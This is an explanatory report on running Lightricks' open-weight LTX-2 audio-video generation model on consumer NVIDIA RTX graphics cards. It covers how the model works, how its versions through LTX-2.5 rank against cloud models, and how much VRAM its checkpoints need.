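# Running LTX-2 locally on NVIDIA RTX consumer graphics cards

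## What LTX-2 is and what was announced in January 2026

LTX-2 is an AI model that generates video clips of up to 20 seconds with sound, including speech, background noise and music. Users supply a written description and can add a still image or other footage as a starting point. Lightricks, an Israeli software company known for the photo-editing app Facetune, developed LTX-2 and put its files online for anyone to download in January 2026. Comparable models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo ran only on their owners' servers. Lightricks said people could run LTX-2 at home on a gaming graphics card. In the same week, NVIDIA, which makes the GeForce RTX line of such cards, announced software to make the model faster, reduce the memory it needs and bring its clips to 4K (3840 by 2160 pixels).

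### The files Lightricks released

Lightricks (2026) gives 5 January 2026 as the release date in its licence. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues submitted the research paper, *LTX-2* (2026), the next day, during the week of the CES consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.

The main item was the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. LTX-2 has about 19 billion of them. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* offers them as several checkpoints, which are files that each hold one version of the model:

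- the full model in BF16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number
- the same model in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which make the file smaller at some cost in precision
- a distilled model, which Lightricks trained to finish a clip in 8 rounds of computation
- a LoRA, or small add-on file, that gives the full model the speed of the distilled one
- two upscalers, one that doubles width and height and one that doubles the frame rate.

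These upscalers work on the model's compressed form of the video, before the final frames exist, while NVIDIA's upscaler, described below, enlarges finished frames. Lightricks also published more LoRAs, some to steer the camera and others to make a clip follow the depth, outlines or body poses in existing footage.

The weights came with three code packages: the model definition, the pipelines that run it, and a trainer. Users can use the trainer to teach the model a new style, movement or likeness, which Lightricks says can take less than an hour in many settings. In the company's release post, *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source*, Johnson described the package as a full development stack, but she did not list the training videos among its contents. "Open weights" is more accurate than "open source" here because larger companies need a paid licence.

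Zeev Farbman, Lightricks' co-founder and chief executive, said in a statement in GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model* that the model was "designed to run locally on consumer GPUs" (the processors on graphics cards). The same article credits the model with clips of up to 20 seconds in native 4K at 50 frames per second, where "native" means that the model generates the picture at that size without a separate program to enlarge it. Johnson was a little more careful about the hardware, writing of "modern consumer GPUs" in one paragraph and "high-end consumer GPUs" in another. The only consumer card she named was the RTX 5090, the most expensive one NVIDIA sells. Neither she nor Farbman stated how much memory a card needs.

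### Graphics cards and their memory

Most of what follows depends on memory. A graphics card has its own memory, called VRAM, while the rest of the computer uses system RAM on the motherboard. The GPU on an RTX 5090 can read VRAM at almost 1,800 gigabytes per second. Data in system RAM first has to cross the PCIe link between the motherboard and the card. PCIe 5.0, the fastest version on current GeForce cards, carries only about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction at full width. The RTX 5090 therefore takes about 0.006 seconds to read 10 GB of weights from VRAM, but at least 0.16 seconds to fetch them from system RAM, and twice that over the older PCIe 4.0.

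The sixth of a second adds up because LTX-2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes part of it at each step until a video remains. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* recommends 20 steps for the full model. Each step runs the unfinished clip through every layer of the network at least once, so the GPU needs all the weights each time. Any weights that do not fit in VRAM have to cross the slow link again at every step.

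In BF16 each weight takes two bytes, so 19 billion weights take about 38 GB. No GeForce card has that much VRAM. The table gives the VRAM of the desktop cards in the last three generations, as listed in NVIDIA's *Compare GeForce Graphics Cards*.

| Series and first release | Architecture | PCIe version | VRAM of the main desktop cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 30 (2020) | Ampere | 4.0 | 3090 Ti and 3090: 24 GB; 3080 Ti: 12 GB; 3080: 10 or 12 GB; 3070 Ti, 3070 and 3060 Ti: 8 GB; 3060: 8 or 12 GB |
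| RTX 40 (2022) | Ada Lovelace | 4.0 | 4090: 24 GB; 4080 Super, 4080 and 4070 Ti Super: 16 GB; 4070 Ti, 4070 Super and 4070: 12 GB; 4060 Ti: 8 or 16 GB; 4060: 8 GB |
| RTX 50 (2025) | Blackwell | 5.0 | 5090: 32 GB; 5080 and 5070 Ti: 16 GB; 5070: 12 GB; 5060 Ti: 8 or 16 GB; 5060 and 5050: 8 GB |

Only four of these models have at least 24 GB of memory, and only the RTX 5090 has more. Newer cards do not always have more memory than older ones. The RTX 5060 has 8 GB, while the larger version of the old RTX 3060 has 12 GB. Laptop chips often have less memory than desktop cards of the same name. The laptop RTX 5090, for example, has 24 GB. The cheaper 50-series cards, up to the RTX 5060 Ti, also use a PCIe link of half the usual width, so the cards that most need to use system RAM access it more slowly.

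The card's generation also determines which number formats it can calculate in directly. Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, support FP8, the 8-bit format that Lightricks used for LTX-2, from the RTX 40 series onward. Only the RTX 50 series supports NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Cards without that support can still store weights in either format, but they have to convert them before calculating.

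### What NVIDIA announced at CES

Most people who run LTX-2 at home use ComfyUI, an open-source program in which the user builds a workflow by connecting boxes called nodes. For example, one node loads the model, another takes the prompt, and another runs the denoising steps. Beginners can use ready-made templates instead of connecting the nodes themselves. Nearly everything NVIDIA announced for video at CES changed or added to ComfyUI.

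Over some months, NVIDIA's engineers had made ComfyUI 40% faster on the company's cards, according to the post. The latest update added support for the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. NVIDIA wrote that these changes together made generation up to three times faster and cut VRAM use by as much as 60%, with the largest gains on RTX 50 cards in the 4-bit format.

Using those formats requires checkpoints stored in them, and NVIDIA listed LTX-2 among the models that had both. Its other launch texts differ slightly. *Open Source AI Tool Upgrades Speed Up LLM and Diffusion Models* (2026), an NVIDIA post for developers, includes LTX-2 among the models with 4-bit and 8-bit checkpoints in one section but lists only its BF16 and 8-bit versions in another. The quick-start guide also omits the 4-bit version. However, ComfyUI announced both smaller versions in its launch post, and Lightricks' model card includes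 the 4-bit file, so the shorter lists were probably incomplete.

For models that still do not fit, NVIDIA and ComfyUI's developers had improved a feature called weight streaming, or offloading, which keeps part of the model in system RAM and copies each piece to the card when the GPU needs it. According to the developer post, the copying runs alongside the calculation, which hides some of the delay. NVIDIA notes in its guide that streaming still reduces speed.

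The two remaining items were a ComfyUI node for RTX Video Super Resolution, NVIDIA's upscaler, which enlarges a clip to 4K, and a pipeline for generating video from a 3D scene. In the pipeline, an artist lays out the scene in Blender, a free 3D program, and turns it into realistic first and last frames. LTX-2 then generates the motion between them, and the upscaler enlarges the result.

Only part of this was available that week. Users could get the LTX-2 weights and the ComfyUI updates, including weight streaming, but NVIDIA promised the upscaler node and the complete video workflow for "next month", meaning February. Its post could easily have been read as saying that everything was ready, because it introduced the pipeline "today" and described the upscaler in the present tense. The available part was also rough at first. ComfyUI told users to install its nightly build, an untested daily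 version, because the ordinary desktop edition did not yet support LTX-2. Two comments under ComfyUI's post are little more than error messages, one about data that was in system RAM when the program needed it on the graphics card.

The upscaler took longer than NVIDIA had said. In March 2026, at the Game Developers Conference in San Francisco, NVIDIA announced that the upscaler node was available. The workflow NVIDIA eventually published follows the January plan but replaces LTX-2 with its successor, LTX-2.3.

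### Versions from October 2025 to December 2026

Several models carry the LTX-2 name, and they differ enough that a memory or speed figure means little without a version attached.

- **October 2025.** Lightricks announced LTX-2 on 23 October as a service on its own servers. SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025) reported the company's claim that it could make a six-second clip in as little as five seconds.
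- **January 2026.** Lightricks released the weights of LTX-2, with 19 billion parameters (another word for weights).
- **March 2026.** LTX-2.3 followed, with 20.9 billion parameters according to GamesBeat's *LTX launches AI model capable of generating 4K-quality creative videos*. It brought a new encoder and decoder for finer detail, upright video for phones, and LTX Desktop, a free video editor that runs the model on the user's own machine.
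- **August 2026.** LTX-2.5 came out on 11 August with 22 billion parameters, as ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* (2026) reported. It can produce several connected shots in one run, where earlier versions made a single continuous shot.

The five-second figure from October does not apply to home computers. In *Introducing LTX-2*, Johnson attributed the faster-than-playback speed to a system that spreads the work over several GPUs. Her post gave both late November 2025 and January 2026 as release dates for the weights, and the January date was correct. By then, the maximum clip length had doubled from 10 seconds to 20.

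GamesBeat reported in March that LTX-2 had more than three million downloads in its first month from Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, and nearly five million by the time LTX-2.3 appeared. These figures don't show how many of the people who downloaded the model had a card that could run it well.

LTX-2.5 was still the newest version in early December 2026. LTX's *API Changelog* (2026), which records changes to the company's online service, lists no later model up to 2 December, and its 4 December entry concerns a tool for editing existing shots. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes how a Hugging Face engineer chose LTX-2.5 in late November as a video model to try on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. The changelog also records that the company removed LTX-2, the January model, from its online service on 16 August, five days after LTX-2.5 came out. Anyone who had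 already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

LTX is now the name of a company as well as a model. Lightricks is splitting its video-model business from its photo apps, and Farbman runs the new firm. The two companies expect to complete the separation by the end of 2026 if the Israel Tax Authority approves, according to Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026). Newer documentation therefore comes from LTX and older material from Lightricks, though largely the same people are behind both.

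### Three claims to test

For someone with a gaming PC, the main claims in the January announcements are that LTX-2 fits on consumer cards, runs up to three times faster, and makes 4K video. All three depend on wording that the two companies left vague.

NVIDIA's quick-start guide has settings for cards with as little as 8 GB of VRAM, but they produce four-second clips at 540p, half the height of full HD. LTX's *System Requirements* lists a minimum of 32 GB for LTX-2.5, the current version. Among the cards in the table, only the RTX 5090 has that much, and LTX recommends an A100 or H100, both data-center processors. Both documents can be right, because weight streaming lets a model run on a card with too little VRAM to hold it, though generating a clip may then take longer.

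NVIDIA's claim of a threefold speedup compares PCs with their own earlier performance, not with an online service. The chart in its developer post covers September 2025 to January 2026. The gain combines the work on ComfyUI with a switch to 4-bit numbers on an RTX 50 card, and owners of RTX 30 and 40 cards cannot expect all of it. NVIDIA wrote "up to 3x" in its CES post but "an average of 3x" in the developer post, and by March it was giving a figure of 2.5x.

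By 4K, Lightricks meant that the model generates video at that resolution, while NVIDIA's pipeline generates video at a lower resolution and upscales it to 4K, which puts much less load on the card. In their January announcements, neither company named a consumer card that can generate 20 seconds of native 4K video at 50 frames per second, or said how long that would take.

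## How LTX-2 makes a clip, and how good the clips are

LTX-2 needs as much computing to make a clip of a quiet landscape as one of a car chase of the same size and length. Whatever the prompt describes, the GPU runs the same network over the same number of tokens (the small blocks of video or sound that the network processes). The amount of computing depends on the number of tokens and how many times the network runs, which both follow from the design that HaCohen and colleagues describe in the LTX-2 paper.

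### From prompt to clip

Suppose a user asks for a five-second clip in which a man in a workshop hits a nail three times with a hammer and says "Nearly done." The model has to produce the pictures, three bangs in time with the hammer, and a voice that matches the man's lips.

The prompt first goes to Gemma 3, a Google language model whose 12 billion weights are in addition to LTX-2's 19 billion. LTX-2 doesn't have Gemma write any text. It uses the numbers Gemma computes for each word, taken from all of Gemma's layers instead of just the last one. According to HaCohen and colleagues, the early layers contain more information about how words sound, and the later layers more about what they mean. LTX-2 needs both because it generates speech as well as video.

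Gemma processes text from left to right, so its numbers for "man" contain nothing about the hammer later in the sentence. A smaller network, the text connector, makes up for this by combining information from the whole prompt in both directions. It also adds extra slots, which the paper calls thinking tokens, to gather information about the whole prompt. Despite the name, they contain no reasoning in words. LTX-2 has one connector for video and another for sound.

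The connectors feed the main network, a diffusion transformer with two streams. The video stream has 14 billion weights and the audio stream has 5 billion. The paper's conclusion gives 13 billion and 3 billion instead, without explaining the difference. The larger figures add up to the 19 billion in the checkpoints' names, so they are probably correct for the downloadable model.

Both streams have the same number of layers, and each layer does four things in order:

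1. Video tokens exchange information with other video tokens, and audio tokens with other audio tokens. This is self-attention.
2. Each stream takes in information from the prompt.
3. The two streams exchange information with each other.
4. A small network processes each token on its own.

The exchange between the streams keeps the bangs in time with the hammer. In this exchange, LTX-2 encodes when each token occurs but not where it is in the picture, which makes it easier to match a sound at two seconds with the frames at two seconds. Information has to flow both ways because the man's lips depend on the speech, while the echo of the hammer depends on the room. If a program finished a silent video before adding sound, it could no longer adjust the lips to the voice.

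The clip starts as random noise in both streams. HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025), in *LTX-Video*, explained the method for the silent model that came before LTX-2. In training, they mixed the compressed form of real clips with noise:

noisy latent = (1 − n) × clean latent + n × noise

Here n is the noise level, between 0 and 1. The network learned to predict the difference between the noise and the clean latent. To make a clip, the program starts from pure noise at n = 1 and subtracts part of the predicted difference at each step until n reaches 0. If the user supplies a starting image, the program uses it as the first frame, with little or no noise added, and the network generates the rest of the clip to match.

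After the last step, a decoder turns the video latent into frames. A second decoder turns the audio latent into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. A network called a vocoder then converts the spectrogram into stereo sound with 24,000 samples per second. That is enough for clear speech, but LTX-2's soundtracks lack the highest frequencies that a CD, with 44,100 samples per second, can hold.

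### Compression and the number of tokens

LTX-2 inherits its compressed video format from LTX-Video. Each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels over 8 frames, or 8,192 pixels. With three color values per pixel, the block holds 24,576 numbers, which the encoder compresses to 128, a ratio of 192 to 1.

Lightricks requires widths and heights that are multiples of 32, and frame counts that are one more than a multiple of 8. The encoder stores the first frame separately, which accounts for the extra frame and also lets it accept a single image. A 121-frame clip, about five seconds at 24 frames per second, therefore has 1 + 120/8 = 16 positions in time. At 1280 by 704 pixels, it has 40 blocks across and 22 down, which gives 40 × 22 × 16 = 14,080 tokens.

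The heights of full HD (1080) and 4K (2160) are not multiples of 32, so the table rounds them up to the next multiple. The last column shows how much computation self-attention in the video stream takes, relative to the smallest clip.

| Picture size | Frames | Blocks across × down × in time | Video tokens | Attention work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 704 | 121 | 40 × 22 × 16 | 14,080 | 1 |
| 1920 × 1088 | 121 | 60 × 34 × 16 | 32,640 | 5.4 |
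| 3840 × 2176 | 121 | 120 × 68 × 16 | 130,560 | 86 |
| 3840 × 2176 | 1,001 | 120 × 68 × 126 | 1,028,160 | about 5,300 |

Attention work grows this fast because the network compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons. The rest of the network handles tokens one at a time, so its work only doubles. A five-second 4K clip therefore takes between 9 and 86 times as much total work as the smallest clip. The bottom row is the 20 seconds of native 4K at 50 frames per second from the January launch. It has 73 times as many tokens as the top row, which helps explain why neither Lightricks nor NVIDIA named a consumer card that could generate it in one go.

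Sound adds very few tokens. Each audio token covers about 1/25 of a second, so the workshop clip has around 126 of them. This low count is also why the audio stream can be much smaller than the video stream.

Most video models use many more tokens for the same clip. In the LTX-Video paper, HaCohen and colleagues listed competitors with 1,024 or 2,048 pixels per token. At 1,024, the smallest clip in the table would have 109,120 tokens instead of 14,080, and attention would take 60 times as much computation. Other developers have since increased compression, but not to LTX-2's level. *KVAE-3.0* (2026), a paper on video encoders, lists blocks of 16 by 16 pixels over 4 frames for HunyuanVideo-1.5, the smaller Wan 2.2 and MiniMax H3. LTX-2's blocks cover eight times as many pixels.

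Compressing 24,576 numbers into 128 loses information about fine details such as hair and small text, and about fast movement, so the decoder has to fill in something plausible. For LTX-Video, Lightricks trained the decoder to also do the last denoising step, in pixels. In an internal test, viewers strongly preferred the results to those of an ordinary decoder, especially in scenes with a lot of motion, though the paper gives no percentages.

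### Guidance and the distilled model

If the program runs the network only once per step, the clip often follows the prompt loosely. Guidance is the usual remedy. The program runs the network again without the prompt, looks at how the two predictions differ, and exaggerates the difference. LTX-2 does this for the prompt and also for the link between sound and picture. For each stream, the formula is:

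guided prediction = M(x, t, m) + sₜ × [M(x, t, m) − M(x, ∅, m)] + sₘ × [M(x, t, m) − M(x, t, ∅)]

M is the network's prediction, x the noisy latent, t the text prompt, m the information from the other stream, and ∅ an empty input. The first bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and sₜ sets how much to exaggerate it. The second bracket is the difference that the other stream makes, and sₘ sets how much to exaggerate that. HaCohen and colleagues set both sₜ and sₘ to 3 for video. For audio, they set sₜ to 7 and sₘ to 3. They observed that a higher sₘ improved the timing between sound and picture, but published no measurements.

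The formula contains three different predictions, so each step takes three passes through the network. NVIDIA recommends 20 steps for the full model, which makes 60 passes per clip. *Efficient Audio-Visual Generation via Synchrony-Aware Cross-Modal Sparse Attention* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, ran LTX-2.3 for 30 steps at low resolution, then 3 more to refine an enlarged version. With full guidance, the first stage alone would take 90 passes. A later section covers two-stage pipelines like this one.

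The distilled model needs 8 steps of one pass each. Going from 60 passes to 8 cuts the denoising work by a factor of 7.5. That is a larger reduction than any number format can achieve, and it doesn't require a particular graphics card.

Lightricks describes the distilled model as "8 steps, CFG=1", where CFG is the strength of text guidance. In most software, a CFG of 1 turns guidance off, because the program multiplies the whole difference between the predictions with and without the prompt by that number. The paper's formula adds an extra share of that difference, so its value of 3 corresponds to a setting of 4 in that software. The distilled model also needs its own fixed sequence of noise levels. Lightricks' *LTX 2.5 Diffusers*, a set of instructions for programmers, warns that entering a number of steps instead applies a generic sequence and lowers quality.

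Distillation reduces quality somewhat, although Lightricks hasn't published a figure for the loss. The company advertises the distilled LTX-2.5 as keeping "much more" of the full model's picture quality, motion and prompt adherence, which implies that earlier distilled versions lost a noticeable amount.

### The speed test on an H100

The main evidence for LTX-2's efficiency is one test in the LTX-2 paper, which compared it with Wan 2.2-14B, an open-weight Alibaba model that makes silent video. On an NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU, LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds to process 121 frames at 720p for a single step without guidance. Wan took 22.30 seconds, about 18 times as long.

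LTX-2 is probably faster than Wan because it processes fewer tokens. The size of the network can't explain the gap, since LTX-2 has more weights and also produces sound. The paper says the gap grows with resolution and length, which fits the arithmetic above, but it gives no timings for larger clips.

The test timed only a single step. At 1.22 seconds per pass, the full model's 60 passes for a clip would take about 73 seconds and the distilled model's 8 about 10 seconds, excluding the time for Gemma and the decoders. Wan may need a different number of steps, so the ratio for complete clips could be larger or smaller than 18. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough to hold all of LTX-2 in BF16. On a gaming card, part of each step can go to copying weights from system RAM, which the test didn't measure. It also didn't compare how good the clips looked.

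### What LTX-2.5 changed

According to ComfyUI Wiki, LTX-2.5, the August 2026 version, keeps the two streams, the exchange between them and the two-part guidance. Lightricks mainly replaced the parts before and after the main network.

The text encoder is now a customized version of Gemma 4, again with 12 billion weights. It should lose fewer details when a prompt describes several characters, actions and camera moves. Users can't substitute Google's standard Gemma 4, because the software checks for the LTX version, according to *LTX-2.5* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Runpod.

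The process ends with a new video decoder, itself a diffusion model, which takes the idea behind LTX-Video's decoder further. Lightricks says it produces sharper faces, textures and on-screen text. It is also more demanding to run, so the company offers a faster conventional decoder as well.

Most visibly, LTX-2.5 can now generate several shots in one pass. A user could ask for a wide view of the workshop, then a cut to the man's face, and the model should keep his appearance, his voice and the lighting the same. An optional component sets the clip's length based on the prompt. Lightricks says that LTX-2.5 also adjusts its computing to the complexity of the scene, so the landscape and the car chase may no longer need the same amount of computing.

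### Do the clips match those of cloud models?

HaCohen and colleagues wrote that people rated LTX-2's clips about as highly as clips from Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, and well above clips from Ovi, another open model with sound. Participants judged realism, sound quality and synchronization. The paper doesn't report the number of participants, the number of clips they saw or their scores, so readers can't tell how close LTX-2's ratings were to those of Veo 3 and Sora 2.

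A year earlier, the same team had published much more about its test of LTX-Video. Twenty people compared pairs of clips generated from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 starting images, without knowing which model had made each clip. LTX-Video won 85% of its text-to-video comparisons and 91% of those that started from an image. The other models were of similar size and did not include the leading cloud services.

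The LTX-2 paper's other evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its voters see two clips made from the same prompt or image, without the models' names, and pick the one they prefer. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups.

On 6 November 2025, LTX-2 ranked third for video from images and fourth for video from text, ahead of Sora 2 Pro. The rankings covered silent video. Voters saw clips from Lightricks' own service, because the company did not release the weights until two months later. In its press release, Lightricks (2025) called the results preliminary and said the positions could change. It also said it was working with Artificial Analysis on tests before launches.

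LTX-2 did much worse once voters could hear the sound. Its two versions, Fast and Pro, ranked 21st and 22nd out of 23 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* around May 2026. In the ranking without sound, LTX-2 Pro was still the best open-weight model at that time. It trailed Kling 3.0 Pro, a Chinese cloud model, by 116 points without sound and by 189 with it. This comparison is rough because the two rankings use separate scales, but it suggests that LTX-2's sound was weaker than its picture.

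Newer versions of LTX ranked higher than older ones on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August 2026. Of the 31 models, LTX-2 Pro was last, the two LTX-2.3 entries were 26th and 27th, and LTX-2.5 Fast was 20th. By the autumn, LTX-2.5 Fast was 19th of the 23 models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

The table gives the ratings with sound for LTX and two competitors. MiniMax H3 is an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in July 2026. Each row has its own scale, so ratings are only comparable within a row.

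| Ranking with sound | Best LTX entry | Veo 3.1 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from text, about May 2026 | LTX-2.3 Fast: 976 | 1,094 | not yet released |
| Video from an image, August 2026 | LTX-2.5 Fast: 1,043 | 1,084 | 1,184 |
| Video from an image, autumn 2026 | LTX-2.5 Fast: 984 | 1,028 | 1,140 |
| Video from text, open weights only, autumn 2026 | LTX-2.5 Fast: 939 | not included | 1,159 |

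LTX has come fairly close to Veo 3.1. In the May ranking, LTX-2 Pro's 904 points gave it only about a 25% chance against Veo 3.1. In the autumn image ranking, LTX-2.5 Fast was 44 points behind Veo 3.1, so voters should prefer the LTX clip about 44% of the time. But most of the stronger cloud models have moved past Veo, and LTX is no longer the best open-weight option either. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, where the 220-point gap would give LTX-2.5 about a 22% chance against MiniMax H3. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* shows almost the same gap for video made from an image.

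A second voting site, Arena (2026), had no LTX model among its top 15 text-to-video models on 1 December, while MiniMax H3 was 11th. LTX's absence is weaker evidence, because a model appears there only if the site includes it in the voting.

In Lightricks' own blind comparisons, LTX-2.5 won 67% of the time, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 won 65% and MiniMax H3 won 50%, according to DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5*. Runpod noted that Lightricks called these results preliminary. They are hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' rating for LTX-2.5 Fast, which is based on about 5,000 samples and puts it far behind MiniMax H3. Different prompts or settings could explain part of the gap. The Artificial Analysis results deserve more weight when choosing a model, because that company doesn't sell any of the models.

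Lightricks also used software to count visible faults, such as blotches and smeared textures, in clips from 98 prompts. LTX-2.5 Pro had the lowest, and therefore best, score of ten models at 0.28, against 0.46 for MiniMax, 0.74 for LTX-2.3 Pro and 1.20 for Veo 3.1. The new decoder may well produce cleaner frames. But a clip without blotches can still show the wrong action or have poor sound, so this result doesn't contradict the voters.

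Other developers' tests also tend to favor their own models. *Speed by Simplicity* (2026), which introduced the open model daVinci-MagiHuman, reported that raters preferred the model to LTX-2.3 in 60.9% of comparisons. In an independent test eight months later, LTX-2.3 scored 73.6 and daVinci-MagiHuman, running at a lower resolution, scored 67.7.

 Even *Speed by Simplicity* gave LTX-2.3 the best score for physical consistency, meaning how believably objects move and interact.

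*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the independent test, run by researchers at four Chinese universities. They gave twelve models up to 900 prompts that specify which sounds a clip should contain and what should make them. Software and AI judges then scored the clips on 18 measures, from picture quality to whether the right person speaks each line. The overall scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges, with rank correlations of 0.83 for single-shot clips and 0.78 for clips with several shots (1 is perfect agreement).

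On CAST-Bench's single shots, LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 both scored 73.6 out of 100. Veo 3.1 scored 74.5 and the leader, Seedance 2.5, scored 78.1, while Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7 scored lower than LTX. These results are the best independent support for Lightricks' claim. They are more favorable to LTX than the voting, possibly in part because CAST-Bench gives credit for each requested element, while voters choose the clip they like better.

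LTX-2.5 and LTX-2.3 had equal totals but different strengths. LTX-2.5 made more attractive pictures and kept faces more consistent, but its lip synchronization was worse than LTX-2.3's, which was the best of any model in the test. LTX-2.5 also did slightly worse on on-screen text, scoring 0.65 out of 1 compared with 0.70 for LTX-2.3, even though Lightricks lists sharper text among the new decoder's benefits.

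LTX-2.5's main new feature is making clips with several shots, but it did poorly on prompts that asked for them. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on such prompts, and LTX-2.5 scored lowest, with 56.1 against 69.4 for MiniMax H3. It also scored lowest for producing the requested number of shots and for believable motion. Anyone who needs a particular sequence of shots may still get better results by generating them one by one.

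### Known weaknesses

LTX-2 synchronizes sound and video well, but not reliably. *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (2026) describes an LTX-2 clip of a trotting horse in which the hoofbeats come before or after the hooves touch the ground. The hammer in the workshop could be out of sync in the same way. Cloud models make mistakes with sound too. *Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Veo 3.1 clip in which a dog barks but makes no sound.

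HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character when several people speak. LTX-2.5 seems to have the same problem. On CAST-Bench's single-shot speech prompts, its score for sound and speech fell from 75.8 with one speaker to 68.8 with more than one, the largest drop among the nine models compared.

Speech is less accurate in languages and dialects that were rare in the training data. Lightricks warns that sound without speech, such as music or background noise, may be of lower quality. In clips longer than about 20 seconds, sound and picture can drift out of sync and scenes become less varied.

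Simple shots are the safest choice. In a hands-on review of LTX-2, Curious Refuge found that fabric, skin and lighting stayed stable through a single slow camera move. The model had trouble tracking more complicated motion, which the reviewer attributed to the way it compresses groups of frames together. That explanation is a guess, but it fits a format that packs eight frames into each token.

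## How much memory it needs and which cards have it

Generating the five-second workshop clip takes memory for the text encoder, the main network, intermediate results, and the decoder that produces the frames. The original LTX-2's weights alone take up more than 60 GB in BF16, about twice the VRAM of the largest GeForce card, but the GPU doesn't use all the weights at the same time. Published requirements range from 8 GB to 32 GB of VRAM, largely because they make different assumptions about how much the software keeps on the card at once.

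### The memory budget

The main network is the largest item, at 38 GB, and the GPU needs all of it at every step.

The text encoder, Gemma 3, takes another 24 GB. It runs only once, before the first step, and the program can then clear it from VRAM.

The network's layers calculate intermediate results, or activations, for each token, so the memory these need grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The computation for self-attention, which compares tokens with each other, grows much faster, but its memory use doesn't have to. Software such as xFormers, which LTX recommends in *How to Run a Video Generation Model Locally* (2026), compares the tokens in small groups and never stores all the comparisons at once.

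Lightricks' file for LTX-2's video encoder and decoder is only 2.44 GB, but the decoder's output is much larger than its input. The latent for the workshop clip takes 3.6 MB (14,080 tokens of 128 numbers, at two bytes each), while the finished frames contain 327 million color values, or 0.65 GB in the same format. At 4K, the frames would take 6 GB, and the decoder needs additional memory for its intermediate results. A program can therefore complete every denoising step and still run out of memory during decoding.

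The usual remedy is tiling, where the program decodes the picture in overlapping pieces. According to Lightricks, peak memory use then depends on the size of a tile rather than that of the whole video, and the picture changes slightly near the tile borders. Tiling matters most for the new diffusion decoder in LTX-2.5, which can need tens of gigabytes if the user hasn't installed the right attention software.

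How these items add up depends on the program:

- Everything on the card: peak = text encoder + main network + decoder + activations
- One part at a time: peak = the largest of (text encoder), (main network + activations) and (decoder + its working memory)

For LTX-2 in BF16, the first sum is more than 64 GB and the second is 38 GB plus activations. Neither fits on an RTX 5090, so running the model on any GeForce card requires a smaller number format, weight streaming or both.

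### Published file sizes

Lightricks released the 8-bit LTX-2 checkpoint in January and lists its files for the March version in *LTX-2.3* and *LTX-2.3-fp8*. Kijai and DeepBeepMeep, two developers who adapt video models for home computers, separated or compressed the parts of LTX-2, and Aloukik21 did the same for LTX-2.3. The LTX-2.5 sizes come from two sets of copied files, *LTX-2.5 serving bundle* and *LTX-2.5 render subset*. They also come from two smaller conversions, *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4* and vonkaiser's *LTX-2.5 FP8 + NVFP4 Quantized Weights*.

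| Size in GB | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoint, BF16 | not listed | 46.1 | comes as separate files |
| Complete checkpoint, 8-bit | 27.1 | 29.1 to 29.5 | comes as separate files |
| Main network, BF16 | 38 (calculated) | 42 (calculated) | 42.0 |
| Main network, 8-bit | 20.4 | 23.5 | 21 to 21.5 |
| Main network, 4-bit | 14.5 | not listed | 18.7 from Lightricks, 11.1 unofficial |
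| Text encoder, BF16 | 24 (calculated) | 24 (calculated) | 26.3 |
| Text encoder, 8-bit | not listed | not listed | 15.4 |
| Text encoder, 4-bit | not listed | not listed | 7.4 to 8.3 |

In these sizes, a gigabyte is one billion bytes. Memory makers use a gigabyte that is about 7% larger, so a 32 GB card can hold 34.4 GB of files and a 24 GB card can hold 25.8 GB, minus whatever Windows and the display use.

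The smaller formats save less memory than simple division suggests. At one byte per weight, LTX-2 should take 19 GB, but its 8-bit checkpoint is 27.1 GB. The file also contains the encoders and decoders, and Lightricks probably left some of the network's layers in 16 bits. The 4-bit version of the network is also larger than expected, at 14.5 GB instead of 9.5 GB.

LTX-2.5's main network has 19 billion weights, the same as LTX-2 had in January, and takes 37.98 GB in BF16 in *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4*. The text connectors, which process the prompt before denoising starts, add 3.2 billion weights (6.34 GB), bringing the total to the advertised 22 billion. Lightricks' own 42 GB file apparently includes part of the connectors, so software that loads the whole file may keep about 4 GB on the card that the denoising steps don't need.

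The SGLang project, which makes an open-source program for running AI models on servers, has published measurements of LTX-2.5's peak memory use. A clip of 49 frames at 960 by 544 pixels needed 71.1 GB with the main network in BF16 and 53.5 GB with it in FP8. The 17.6 GB difference is almost exactly what FP8 saved on the network. The project seems to use the larger, binary gigabyte, since it lists the 37.98 GB network as 35.37 GB, which would make its figures directly comparable with card sizes.

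The other 35 GB or so did not change. The text encoder, connectors and decoders take up about 30 GB of it, leaving about 6 GB for activations and the software's own needs. SGLang evidently kept everything on the card at once. That makes sense on a server that answers one request after another, but this memory use is a poor guide to what a home PC needs.

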